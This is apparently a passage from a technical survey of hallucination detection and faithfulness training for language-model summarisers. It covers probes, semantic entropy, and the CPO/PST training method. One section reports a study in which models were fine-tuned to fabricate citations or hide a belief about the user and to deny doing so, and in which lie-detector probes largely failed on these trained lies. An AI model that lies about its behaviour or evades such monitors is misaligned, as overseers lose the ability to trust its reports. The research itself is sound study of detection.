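Two other studies suggest that much of what probes detect can also be found in the model's confidence or in the question itself. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed 60% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. The rest could not be recovered from the output, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe that predicted whether answers were correct was only 2.4 percentage points more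 accurate than the best baseline that used the question alone. On obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate, and both differences were within the noise.

None of these results transfers directly to summaries. As *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* points out, correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model need not represent it. A summariser, however, has the source in its input, so it at least has the information needed to compare the summary with the source. It is still unknown how much hidden states would add to a strong text-only checker combined with token probabilities when the task is summarising.

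### Whether the model uses the information

Researchers train a probe after the model is finished, so its score can't tell them whether the model relies on the same information. Belinkov describes an experiment by Elazar and colleagues that tests this by removing what the probe finds. If a linear probe has weights w, they replace each hidden state h with

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w

In the earlier toy example, h was (1.2, −0.5) and w was (1.5, −2), so w·h = 2.8 and w·w = 6.25. This makes h′ about (0.53, 0.40), and w·h′ = 0. The probe now gives every text the same score. Another probe might detect the property in a different direction, so the researchers train a new one on the altered states and repeat the removal. They then let the model continue from the altered states and measure how much worse it performs.

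Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's hidden states and found that losing an easily decoded property did not necessarily do much harm. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property never varied, so that knowing it was useless for the task, and found that probes could sometimes predict it anyway. But Giulianelli and colleagues found a case in which a model did use the information a probe detected. When they used the probe's errors to correct the model's hidden states, the model got better at matching verbs to singular and plural subjects.

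O'Neill and colleagues have shown that pushing hidden states along a probe's direction changes how often a model fabricates in summaries. This shows that the direction can affect the model's behavior. Removing the direction and counting the errors would better test whether the model normally relies on it.

Sometimes a probe seems to decode information that the model doesn't use, or doesn't use enough to change its answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to detect wrong answers from four open models in the Mistral and Llama families. In some cases the probe could identify the correct answer even though the model consistently gave a wrong one. But the probes were trained on labelled answers, so part of the ability to choose between candidate answers may come from the probe rather than the model.

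### Different signals for different tasks

Orgad and colleagues tested probes on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and sentences that test for gender bias. The probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but when the tasks needed different skills, they did no better than measures based on token probabilities. The researchers conclude that models encode several notions of truth, so good results on trivia give little reason to expect good results on summaries.

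Trivia is also an imperfect guide to summaries, because the signal is strongest at the answer itself, and a summary makes many claims and has no single answer token. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe on the last token of a trivia response had an AUROC of 0.71. A probe on the last token of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, had an AUROC of 0.85. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 0.76, so some of what these probes detect must be how hard the question is for the model.

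In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) offered a geometric explanation for poor transfer. For each task, they computed one direction by averaging the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to at most 50 questions. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The tasks were science questions, biology exam questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In five small models, most of the cosines were below 0.17 and none was above about 0.31. The researchers concluded that models keep different kinds of correctness separate, and that hidden states contain more information about correctness than appears in the models' outputs.

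The claim that hidden states contain more information than the output rests on a comparison with only one output measure, the log-probability of each candidate answer. Choosing answers with a task's own direction beat that measure by 10 to 32 percentage points on the science questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. A stronger baseline, like the one Li and colleagues built, might have narrowed that lead. The advantage also disappeared when a model wrote its own answers. On trivia questions, using the science direction to pick from five generated answers was correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer.

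The evidence that the directions are separate is weak too. In a small Qwen model, the science direction raised accuracy on biology questions by 20 points, while the biology direction brought no improvement. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, but the biology direction came from only 10 to 30 examples. A badly estimated direction in a space of 1,536 dimensions will look nearly orthogonal to almost any other, so the apparent separation may have been noise.

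Probes may also transfer poorly because the signals for different tasks appear at different layers. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that takes the last token's hidden state at every layer as input. It compresses each hidden state to 128 numbers and passes the results to a small attention network, which learns how much weight to give each layer.

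The transfer tests used twenty pairs of training and test sets drawn from five collections of factual questions. Averaged over the pairs, the probe's AUROC was between 1% and 6% higher than that of a last-layer probe, depending on the model. Compared with using the layer that had worked best on the training task, it ranged from 1.6% lower to 3.6% higher. The absolute scores were poor. With Llama-7B, a probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.82 on trivia and 0.57 on questions about cities and countries. A simpler probe that joined all the layers without attention also scored 0.57, so reading every layer did not fix the poor transfer.

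### Test sets that are too easy

The highest scores often come from tests that a probe could pass without judging truth or faithfulness. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000 for linear probes on three open models. The test statements follow templates, such as "The capital of France is" followed by "Paris" or "Berlin". On TruthfulQA, where the false answers resemble plausible human mistakes, the same method scored between 0.90 and 0.92.

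The template set has 400 statements but draws on only 78 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, so facts must recur. Aiersilan split the statements into training and test sets by class without keeping repeats of a fact together, so the same fact can appear in both sets. A probe could then score well by learning that "Paris" goes with "France", the kind of memorisation that control tasks expose.

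On HaluEval's questions, the probes scored at least 0.997. But a single number from the model's first layer, measuring how widely the answer's last token spreads its attention, scored between 0.87 and 0.94. Aiersilan suggests that attention is more concentrated when the supplied passage supports the answer. The false answers may also have been longer, which would give attention more tokens to spread over. None of the methods compared uses length alone, so the comparison doesn't rule this out.

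Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that flaws in how test sets are built explain much of the field's reported progress. They found that an artifact of teacher forcing (another name for forced decoding) raised AUROC by up to 0.43 across four of six widely used datasets. Once they controlled for it, most detectors fell to near chance. Two kinds of supervised probe still reached 0.91 on the HaluBench collection, so not all of the signal was an artifact. On RAGTruth, however, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Itkin's classifiers did much better on RAGTruth's individual tokens, so performance probably depends heavily on what the detector judges and what it was trained on.

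These problems make it less surprising that probes failed to transfer between edited and organic summary errors. If a probe has learned to recognise how people insert mistakes, it has little basis for detecting the mistakes a model makes on its own.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Even a probe that works on realistic texts can be wrong about most of the summaries it flags if few summaries are faulty. Suppose a probe catches 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 15% of sound ones. If 350 summaries in a batch of 1,000 are faulty, it catches 280 of them and raises about 98 false alarms, so 74% of its flags are correct. If only 50 are faulty, it catches 40 and raises about 143 false alarms, so 22% of its flags are correct.

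The AUROC is the same in both batches because it compares faulty texts with sound ones, regardless of how common each is. A study can therefore report a high AUROC on a balanced test set for a probe most of whose alarms would be false in practice. The Vectara leaderboard suggests that the lower error rate is more realistic for a good summariser.

An imperfect probe can still help an editor decide which summaries to check. In the batch with 50 faulty summaries, an editor who checked only the 183 flagged ones would see 40 of the faulty ones, while an editor who checked 183 at random would see about nine. Only 1.2% of the unflagged summaries would contain an error. If the model that wrote the summaries has already computed the hidden states, running a linear probe takes very little extra computation. But the probe would be a bad choice for rejecting summaries automatically, because it would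 discard more than three sound ones for every faulty one.

Suresh and colleagues used an imperfect probe to improve question answering. When the probe flagged an answer, the model answered again using a decoding method designed to reduce errors. Averaged over three older models and two datasets, 42% of the original answers were correct. Using the new decoding method for every question raised this to 49%, and using it only for flagged answers raised it to 54%. Selective use did better because the method also makes some correct answers wrong.

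The model could also decline to answer if the probe flagged its second attempt. It declined 27% of questions, and 66% of the answers it gave were correct. These tests used the kinds of question the probe had been trained on. On unfamiliar questions, the probe's AUROC was only 0.57, so using it to select which answers to replace would be almost the same as selecting them at random.

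## Can a probe show how prone a model is to fabricate?

A probe can help estimate how often a model will fabricate when it summarises a given article, but most of the evidence comes from short answers to questions rather than summaries. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show whether the model had made a mistake or had written something despite internal evidence against it.

### Measuring propensity

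Let x be a prompt that contains an article and an instruction to summarise it. The model's propensity to fabricate on that prompt is

π(x) = Σ_s P(s | x) · e(s)

The sum covers every summary s the model could write. P(s | x) is the probability that it writes s, and e(s) is 1 if s contains a faithfulness error and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody can list every possible summary, so researchers estimate π by sampling. Suppose a model summarises the Canberra article 20 times with the same prompt and settings, and 6 of the summaries contain an unsupported claim. The estimated propensity is 6/20, or 0.3. The estimate is rough because there are only 20 samples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.52.

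A single summary is much weaker evidence of how prone the model is to fabricate. Fourteen of the 20 are sound, and a reader who saw only one of those might think the model handled the article reliably. Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, doesn't solve this, because the greedy summary can be sound even if most of the summaries the model would otherwise write are faulty.

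In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model summarise one CNN/DailyMail article 100 times with a fixed prompt. The summaries varied a great deal, with scores for similarity to a human-written summary ranging from 0.41 to 0.71. Similarity doesn't measure faithfulness, so we can't work out from these scores how many of the summaries contained errors. The researchers propose rating summarisers by their stability, which is 1 minus the largest gap between two scores (0.70 here), but a model that gave the same wrong summary every time would be perfectly stable.

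There are three ways to study the risk on the Canberra article:

| Method | Input | What it estimates | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on finished text | Hidden states for one summary | Whether that summary contains an error | High scores for the 6 faulty summaries |
| Probe on the prompt | Hidden states for the article and instruction | The propensity | A single score of 0.3 |
| Repeated sampling | 20 summaries and a verdict on each | The propensity | 6/20 |

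A token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so an article's hidden states are the same whichever summary follows. For this reason, the detector in *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages hidden states over the response alone. A probe that reads only the prompt can rank articles by risk, but it can't distinguish between summaries of the same article. If six of an article's 20 summaries were faulty, a perfect prompt probe would give all 20 a score of 0.3, and its AUROC for picking out the faulty ones would be 0.5, no better than chance.

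A probe on finished text can also estimate propensity if researchers run it on many samples, but they have to correct for its mistakes. The probe in the earlier example catches 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 15% of sound ones. If the true propensity is 30%, it will flag 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 34.5% of summaries, which is fairly close. If the true propensity is 5%, it will flag about 18%, more than three times the true rate. If f is the share it flags, the corrected estimate is (f − 0.15)/(0.80 − 0.15). This correction works only if the probe's error rates are the same on the new article as on the articles used to measure them.

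### Semantic entropy

Repeated sampling is expensive, and someone or something has to check every sample. Semantic entropy, a measure developed by Farquhar and colleagues, removes the need for checking. It measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning, on the theory that a model gives consistent answers when it has the relevant knowledge and arbitrary ones when it doesn't. The calculation has three steps:

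1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if a language-inference model judges that each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. Calculate H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, where p_k is the share of answers in group k.

If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If they split into groups of six, three and one, H is 0.90, and if all ten differ it is 2.30.

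In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict this quantity from a single hidden state. For each question, they recorded a hidden state either at the end of the question or at the end of one greedy answer. They then sampled ten more answers, calculated H from them, and labelled it high or low using the threshold that best split the values into two compact groups. The probe learned to predict this label, so training it did not require knowing the correct answers.

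For short answers, probes at the end of the answer predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes at the end of the question, before the model had written its first token, did only slightly worse. Before it begins to answer, the model therefore already contains information about how much its answers will vary.

Some of that information may be simple. One of the datasets contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow few answers, so a probe could score well there just by recognising that type of question. To test for such shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of high entropy fell too, although its training data had no such passages. This is good evidence that the probe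 tracks uncertainty, though the test used hidden states from the end of the answer rather than the end of the question.

Semantic entropy probes were about as good at detecting wrong answers as probes trained directly on correctness. On datasets left out of training, their average AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. Sampling ten answers and calculating the entropy directly was even more accurate.

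These experiments covered only question answering, and even the "long" answers averaged about 100 characters. Entropy is harder to interpret for summaries. Two faithful summaries can select different facts from an article, which raises the entropy even though neither contains an error. A model can also repeat the same error. If all 20 summaries of the Canberra article added "the capital of Australia", the propensity would be 1 under the strict definition, but the summaries would agree on that claim, so entropy would not reveal the error.

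### Predicting errors from the prompt

A probe can also learn to predict the propensity itself. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that were wrong, y, as the training target. The penalty for a prediction p is the usual one for a probe, except that y can now be a fraction:

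−y log(p) − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

This loss is smallest when p = y. If three of the ten answers are wrong, training pulls the probe's output towards 0.3, whereas a label from one greedy answer would pull it towards 0 or 1. Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that the share of wrong answers is the best unbiased estimate of the true error probability. The estimate's average over repeated experiments equals the true value, and no other unbiased estimate varies less. The proof assumes that the samples are independent and that the checker labels them correctly.

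They tested five models with up to nine billion parameters. The probe takes a learned weighted average of the prompt's hidden states, like the attention-pooling probe of CH-Wang and colleagues. On SQuAD, where answers are short phrases, its AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 for the best probes that also used the answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, its AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.75, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for the best probes that also used the answer. Asking the models to rate their own confidence before answering worked much worse, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.61 across three datasets. Using the share of wrong answers instead of a single label raised the probe's AUROC by up to 0.08, but made no difference in two of 15 cases.

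These scores show that the probe can rank questions by risk, but not that it measures propensity. If it did, the model would get 30% of its answers wrong on questions the probe scores at 0.3.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) inserted a few learned vectors into the prompt and trained them together with a linear probe, leaving the model's own weights fixed. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, this probe did better before the answer was written than an ordinary linear probe did afterwards. The datasets covered trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. Trained on two of these datasets and tested on the third, the method reached an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.63. An earlier system, *FactCheckmate* (2024), predicted errors from the question alone with an accuracy above 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

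Neither 2026 study tested summaries. The main result for summaries comes from *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained small neural networks on Llama-2-7B's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, across 15 kinds of task. For summarisation, the network predicted with 89% accuracy whether the output would count as hallucinated.

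That figure probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. Ji and colleagues labelled outputs with three automatic measures, including word overlap with a reference text. They counted an output as sound if all three measures were favourable and as hallucinated if all three were unfavourable. Mixed cases got no label, which removed the hardest examples. A summary could also score badly on overlap because its wording differed from the reference.

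Hidden states from a different model, Mistral-7B, predicted Llama's results on summaries with 85% accuracy. Most of the signal therefore seems to reflect features of the prompt, such as the article's difficulty or source dataset, rather than anything specific to Llama. The method also transferred poorly between tasks. A network trained on translation was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering.

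Fabrication may be harder to predict from the prompt when the summary is long, because errors accumulate as the model writes. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that the last part of a summary was the least faithful for nearly all the models it tested, although Mistral was often least faithful at the start. The prompt, the model and the sampling settings in principle fix the propensity to fabricate before the first token, but the hidden state at that point may not contain a usable estimate of errors 40 sentences later.

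### Stored knowledge and the source

Two detectors are based on the explanation that models fabricate because they draw too little on the source and too much on knowledge stored in their weights. This explanation fits the phrase "the capital of Australia" well, but it fits the change from "three weeks" to "five weeks" less well, since a model is unlikely to have stored a different length for this closure.

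Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measure the two influences separately. For the source, they take the 10% of source tokens to which an attention head gives the most weight and average their final hidden states. The source score E is the cosine similarity between this average and the final hidden state of the response token. For stored knowledge, they look at the feed-forward networks, which earlier research had linked to the recall of facts. They convert the hidden state into next-word probabilities just before and just after each of these networks, and the knowledge score P is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. A response's overall score, averaged over its tokens, is

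ReDeEP score = Σ αP − Σ βE

The sums cover the later feed-forward networks and the attention heads most closely linked to errors, and α and β are positive weights.

When Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses in RAGTruth were faulty, 1,006 of its 1,024 attention heads had lower average source scores, and its later feed-forward networks had higher knowledge scores. Sun and colleagues also found that the model more often lost information its heads had attended to than failed to attend to it.

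To test whether these parts of the model cause errors, the researchers added noise to the attention heads that copy information and amplified the suspect feed-forward networks. These changes disrupted the model's predictions of faithful responses more than the same changes elsewhere in the model. In a second experiment, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened those networks whenever the ReDeEP score was high, and the adjusted models' answers did better in comparisons made by GPT-4o. This experiment is better evidence for the explanation because it changed what the models wrote.

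*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) measures how much a response relies on its source by running the response through a model twice, once with the real source and once with a random document, and comparing the next-word probabilities at each token. After "will close for", the model might give "three" a probability of 0.9 with the Canberra article but only 0.1 with a random document. After "Canberra, the capital of", it would give "Australia" a probability near 1 in both cases, which suggests that the word came from stored knowledge.

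Let m be the average of the word vectors the model might produce next, each scaled to length 1 and weighted by its probability. With LUMINA's default settings, the source score for a token works out as

E = ½ ‖m_real − m_random‖²

The knowledge score I is higher when the model settles on its most probable next word only in its later layers. LUMINA subtracts E from I, giving them equal weight, and averages the result over the response. It needs no labelled training data.

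Yeh and colleagues checked that the scores behaved as their names imply. The source score was higher when the model had documents than when it had none, and higher for summaries than for question answering. The knowledge score was higher without documents, and higher when the model turned structured data into text than when it summarised. All the differences were statistically significant, but each test used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even small differences significant.

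The table gives AUROCs on RAGTruth. The first two columns come from Sun and colleagues, who used semantic entropy probes as a baseline, and the last two from Yeh and colleagues, who reran ReDeEP.

| Model | Semantic entropy probe | ReDeEP, original | ReDeEP, rerun | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.714 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.809 | 0.824 | 0.806 | 0.857 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.700 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.745 |
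| Mistral-7B | – | – | 0.762 | 0.769 |

LUMINA scored higher than the rerun of ReDeEP on three of the four models, though on Mistral an older method based on token probabilities scored 0.780. ReDeEP scored only 0.015 to 0.052 higher than the semantic entropy probe, so separating the two influences improved detection modestly.

These results pool summaries with question answering and data-to-text writing, so they don't show how well either method works on summaries alone. LUMINA's own checks confirmed that its scores differ between tasks. If error rates also differ between tasks, part of its AUROC could come from recognising the task.

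LUMINA also works when one model reads another's text. On responses by Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B detected errors at least about as well as Llama-3-8B did. This is useful in practice, but it weakens the score as an explanation of why a response went wrong, because Llama-2-7B's scores can't directly measure how much Llama-3-8B drew on its own stored knowledge. They may mostly measure how well the source predicts the text.

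### Mistakes and knowing falsehoods

Suppose an article says that the light rail will close for three weeks, but summaries from two models both say five. One model misread the article, while the other encoded the correct figure internally but wrote "five" because of its training. Both summaries contain the same faithfulness error. A probe trained only on supported and unsupported text would see the same label in both cases, so its training wouldn't teach it to tell them apart.

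The best test of detectors built for this purpose is from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (June 2026) defined a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. To get examples, they trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to behave in a particular way and deny it when asked. One kind fabricated academic citations when answering questions about AI safety. Another assumed that the user was female while denying any knowledge of the user's gender.

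The researchers kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks where the belief would matter, such as translating a sentence into French, in which some word endings depend on the user's gender. Models trained to assume a gender did so in 60% of cases when based on the older Qwen version and 78% when based on the newer one. This is evidence that they had learned more than a memorised denial.

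Cooney and colleagues tested two probes. The Apollo probe averages its scores over the tokens of a response. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the hidden state at the model's yes-or-no answer to whether it has just lied. A third detector uses the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The table compares the median scores on lies induced by a prompt with those on lies told by the specially trained models.

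| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUROCs fell less than the balanced accuracies. Both probes could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, but thresholds set on ordinary responses no longer worked. The detectors also seem to have failed for different reasons. When a prompt, rather than training, made a model conceal its belief about the user's gender, the Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its decline. The other two detectors were near chance even when the model was only prompted, so they probably couldn't detect this kind of lie at all.

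A separate model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this model because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

The study didn't test summaries and used only two closely related base models. It ran the detectors on the models' denials rather than on the fabricated citations themselves. Even so, it is strong evidence against treating a probe's positive result as proof of a lie, since detectors trained specifically to find lies failed when the lies came from a different source. A faithfulness probe provides even less evidence of lying, because it can rank summaries by their risk of error without showing whether the model believed what it wrote or intended to mislead.

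An estimate of propensity under one prompt also may not hold under another. A model with a propensity to fabricate of 0.3 when told to summarise the Canberra article might have one of 0.1 when told to use only stated facts, and nearly 1 when told to invent a detail. A training method from 2024 deliberately increases this kind of difference. It uses contrastive preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one output to another for the same prompt, to favour faithful summaries under one instruction and fabricated ones under another. Researchers therefore have to run the probe or sample summaries again for each new instruction, and a probe trained under the old instruction may no longer be accurate.

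## How does probing-based training work?

Probing-based training uses probes to choose which layers of a summariser to fine-tune. Feng, Fan and colleagues (2024) call this probing-based specific training (PST) in *Improving Factual Consistency of News Summarization by Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They combined it with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), an objective that trains a model to write faithful summaries under one instruction and unfaithful ones under another. At one point they also call their model DECENT, a name left over from an earlier version of the paper.

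### From the article to plausible invention

Feng and colleagues note that large language models make fewer crude mistakes, such as mixing up names, than older summarisers, but more subtle ones. A model may add details that fit the article, turn two separate facts into cause and effect, overgeneralise, or present speculation as fact. In their example, detectives believe a murdered man was targeted because people thought he kept a lot of money at home. One faulty summary gives the money itself as the reason, which presents a belief as fact.

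They explain such errors as a slip between two tendencies, from staying with the article to imagining with the help of stored knowledge. The idea comes from *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), which trained models to give two answers to each question, one from a supplied passage and one from memory. One training example changed a passage about the country that borders Belarus and Romania to name Brazil, and the model had to answer "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory. After training on original, altered, empty and irrelevant passages, the largest model gave the same answer from both sources for only 18% of the altered passages. A model can therefore learn to keep the two sources apart, at least for short answers.

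The comparison with summaries is loose because "Ukraine" is correct and was stored in the model, while Feng and colleagues train on sentences that an article doesn't support. Like the "five weeks" error, those sentences need not come from stored knowledge. Their second instruction, which they call internal, is to write a summary with errors, and it doesn't mention stored knowledge.

### The LESSON dataset

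Earlier researchers also trained summarisers to tell true text from false, but they created the false text by swapping names or by masking words and filling the gaps. Feng and colleagues argue that such synthetic errors don't resemble the mistakes of large language models, so they collected errors that models had actually made. Their dataset, LESSON, contains 10,280 summaries by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama, Vicuna and Tulu models. The researchers told every model to write a summary consistent with the article, so the errors are failures to follow that instruction.

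| | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 6,166 | 4,114 |
| With no false sentence | 3,521 | 2,752 |
| With at least one false sentence | 2,645 | 1,362 |
| Average length in words | 35 | 70 |

Before labelling, the researchers removed summaries that were too long, ended in a fragment, mixed languages or contained stray symbols such as emojis. They then split each summary into sentences and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 separately to list the sentences that were inconsistent with the article. A sentence counts as false if either model lists it. In one example about a football draw, GPT-4 listed only the second of two sentences and ChatGPT listed both, so both count as false.

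This rule catches more errors than either model does alone, but it also wrongly flags some true sentences. Feng and colleagues accept this because they expect strict labels to teach a model more careful wording. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) also combines several unreliable metrics to build training data, but discards the cases on which the metrics strongly disagree.

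The researchers chose to label sentences because a single label for a long summary would mark many true sentences as false along with one false one. Labeling single words could miss where an error starts, because a model writes one token at a time and a word that looks correct can commit it to an error. After "The closure follows", for example, a model has to name an earlier event, even if the article mentions none. An annotator would probably mark only the invented event.

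In LESSON, ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote 52% of the summaries with no false sentence, but only 16% of those with at least one. A model trained on LESSON could therefore learn to imitate ChatGPT and GPT-4 when told to be consistent, and weaker models when told to be inconsistent. Some of that imitation might improve faithfulness, but it isn't the same as learning to compare a summary with its source. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also labelled all the summaries, including their own.

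### One summary under two instructions

Both training prompts start with the article. The contextual instruction continues "Write a summary consistent with the above article", and the internal instruction replaces "consistent" with "inconsistent". Both limit the summary to 40 words. The CNN/DailyMail summaries in LESSON average 70 words, so either the models often ignored the limit or the researchers used a different one there.

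For each token w of a summary, let P_C(w) be the probability that the model gives it under the contextual instruction, after the article and the earlier tokens of the summary. Let P_I(w) be the same probability under the internal instruction. If every sentence of the summary is true, then

incentive = Σ log P_C(w)

penalty = Σ log(1 − P_I(w))

and both sums cover all the summary's tokens. If any sentence is false, the instructions change places:

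incentive = Σ log P_I(w)

penalty = Σ log(1 − P_C(w))

Now both sums cover only the tokens of the false sentences. In either case the full objective is

L = incentive + 0.05 × penalty

The incentive rewards the model for giving a high probability to text that fits the instruction, and the penalty term discourages text that breaks it. A faulty summary fits the internal instruction, so under that instruction the incentive rewards the model for giving the summary a high probability.

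Each term in L is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive, and it rises towards zero as the model follows the instructions better. Training must therefore increase L. Feng and colleagues call the terms losses but print them without the minus signs that losses would need. Standard training software minimises losses, so anyone reimplementing the method should give it −L. Minimising L as printed would train the model to do the opposite of what each instruction asks.

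An older loss, from *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019), has the same form but includes the minus signs. It was designed to make models repeat themselves less. It adds −log P for the correct next token to −α log(1 − P) for tokens that have already appeared, where α sets the strength of the penalty, and training minimises the total. This loss treats tokens differently after the same text, whereas CPO's treatment of a given token depends on the instruction before it.

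### A worked example

Suppose a model has written this summary of the Canberra article:

- "Canberra's light rail will close for three weeks in July."
- "The closure follows a string of breakdowns."
- "Buses will run in its place."

The article doesn't mention breakdowns, so the second sentence is false and the summary counts as faulty. Only the tokens of that sentence enter L. Training makes all of them, including harmless ones such as "The closure", more likely under the internal instruction and less likely under the contextual one.

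The first and third sentences are true, and they add nothing to L under either instruction because they don't belong in an answer to the internal instruction and don't violate the contextual one. The first still has an indirect effect, because the model reads it before predicting the second, but the third comes too late to have one. If the second sentence were removed, all the remaining tokens would count toward L, and training would make them more likely under the contextual instruction and less likely under the internal one.

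Take one token of the false sentence, say "breakdowns", and suppose that the model gives it a probability of 0.1 under the internal instruction and 0.4 under the contextual one. Its contribution is

L = log 0.1 + 0.05 × log(1 − 0.4) = −2.303 − 0.026 ≈ −2.33

The table shows how L responds when the two probabilities change.

| Change | Internal | Contextual | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.4 | −2.328 |
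| Encourage it under the internal instruction | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.635 |
| Discourage it under the contextual instruction | 0.1 | 0.2 | −2.314 |
| Do both | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.621 |
| Raise both probabilities | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.644 |

Doubling the internal probability raises L by 0.69, while halving the contextual probability raises it by only 0.014. Even reducing the contextual probability to zero would raise L by no more than 0.026. The difference is also large for the small steps that training takes. A model gives each possible token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. At the starting point, a small rise in this token's score under the internal instruction raises L 45 times as much as an equal fall under the contextual instruction.

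The last row shows the risk that L goes up even though the model has become more likely to fabricate when told to be faithful. This could happen in practice because the two prompts differ by a single word and the same weights process both. The penalty works against this, but only weakly, because its weight is 0.05.

The model must therefore learn to write faithful summaries mostly from the faithful examples, through ordinary fine-tuning. These make up 61% of LESSON, and all their tokens count towards the training loss. The faulty summaries mainly teach the model what to write when told to be inconsistent. They could also help indirectly if the model learns to tell the two kinds of text apart, as Feng and colleagues hope.

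### Other methods called CPO

Two unrelated methods have the same name. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used it for a way of training translation models on pairs of translations. If x is the original sentence, y₁ the better translation and y₂ the worse one, they minimise

−log sigmoid(β log P(y₁ | x) − β log P(y₂ | x)) − log P(y₁ | x)

where β is a constant. This compares two outputs for one prompt. Feng and colleagues compare one output under two prompts, so they need no second summary of the same article and no judgment about which of two summaries is better.

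The shared name could lead someone rebuilding the summary method to use the wrong software. Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*, part of a widely used training library, implements the translation method and expects pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The third CPO method comes from *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Rawal and colleagues, 2025), by a different Feng. It trains a model to prefer the real continuation of a text to several artificial ones.

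### How the probes choose layers

CPO can update all of a model's weights, but PST updates only a few layers, which it chooses again before each epoch (one pass through the training data). The probes learn from a separate dataset, DeFacto, described in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022). Liu, Deb and colleagues built it from 2,561 XSum article summaries written by PEGASUS, an older summariser. Annotators found errors in 1,821 of the summaries and corrected each with as few changes as possible. For example, one summary said that a filmed chase between an iguana and snakes was in the series *Planet Earth II*. The article didn't name the series, so the annotator deleted the title. Each corrected summary is paired with its faulty original.

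The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Put each correct and each incorrect DeFacto summary after its article and the contextual instruction.
2. Run these texts through the model by forced decoding, and record the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
3. For each layer, train a linear probe to tell the correct summaries from the incorrect ones, and measure its accuracy.
4. Rank the layers by accuracy and select the k worst.
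5. Freeze all the other layers and train the selected ones on LESSON for one epoch, so as to increase L.
6. Return to step 2 with the updated model, and stop after five epochs.

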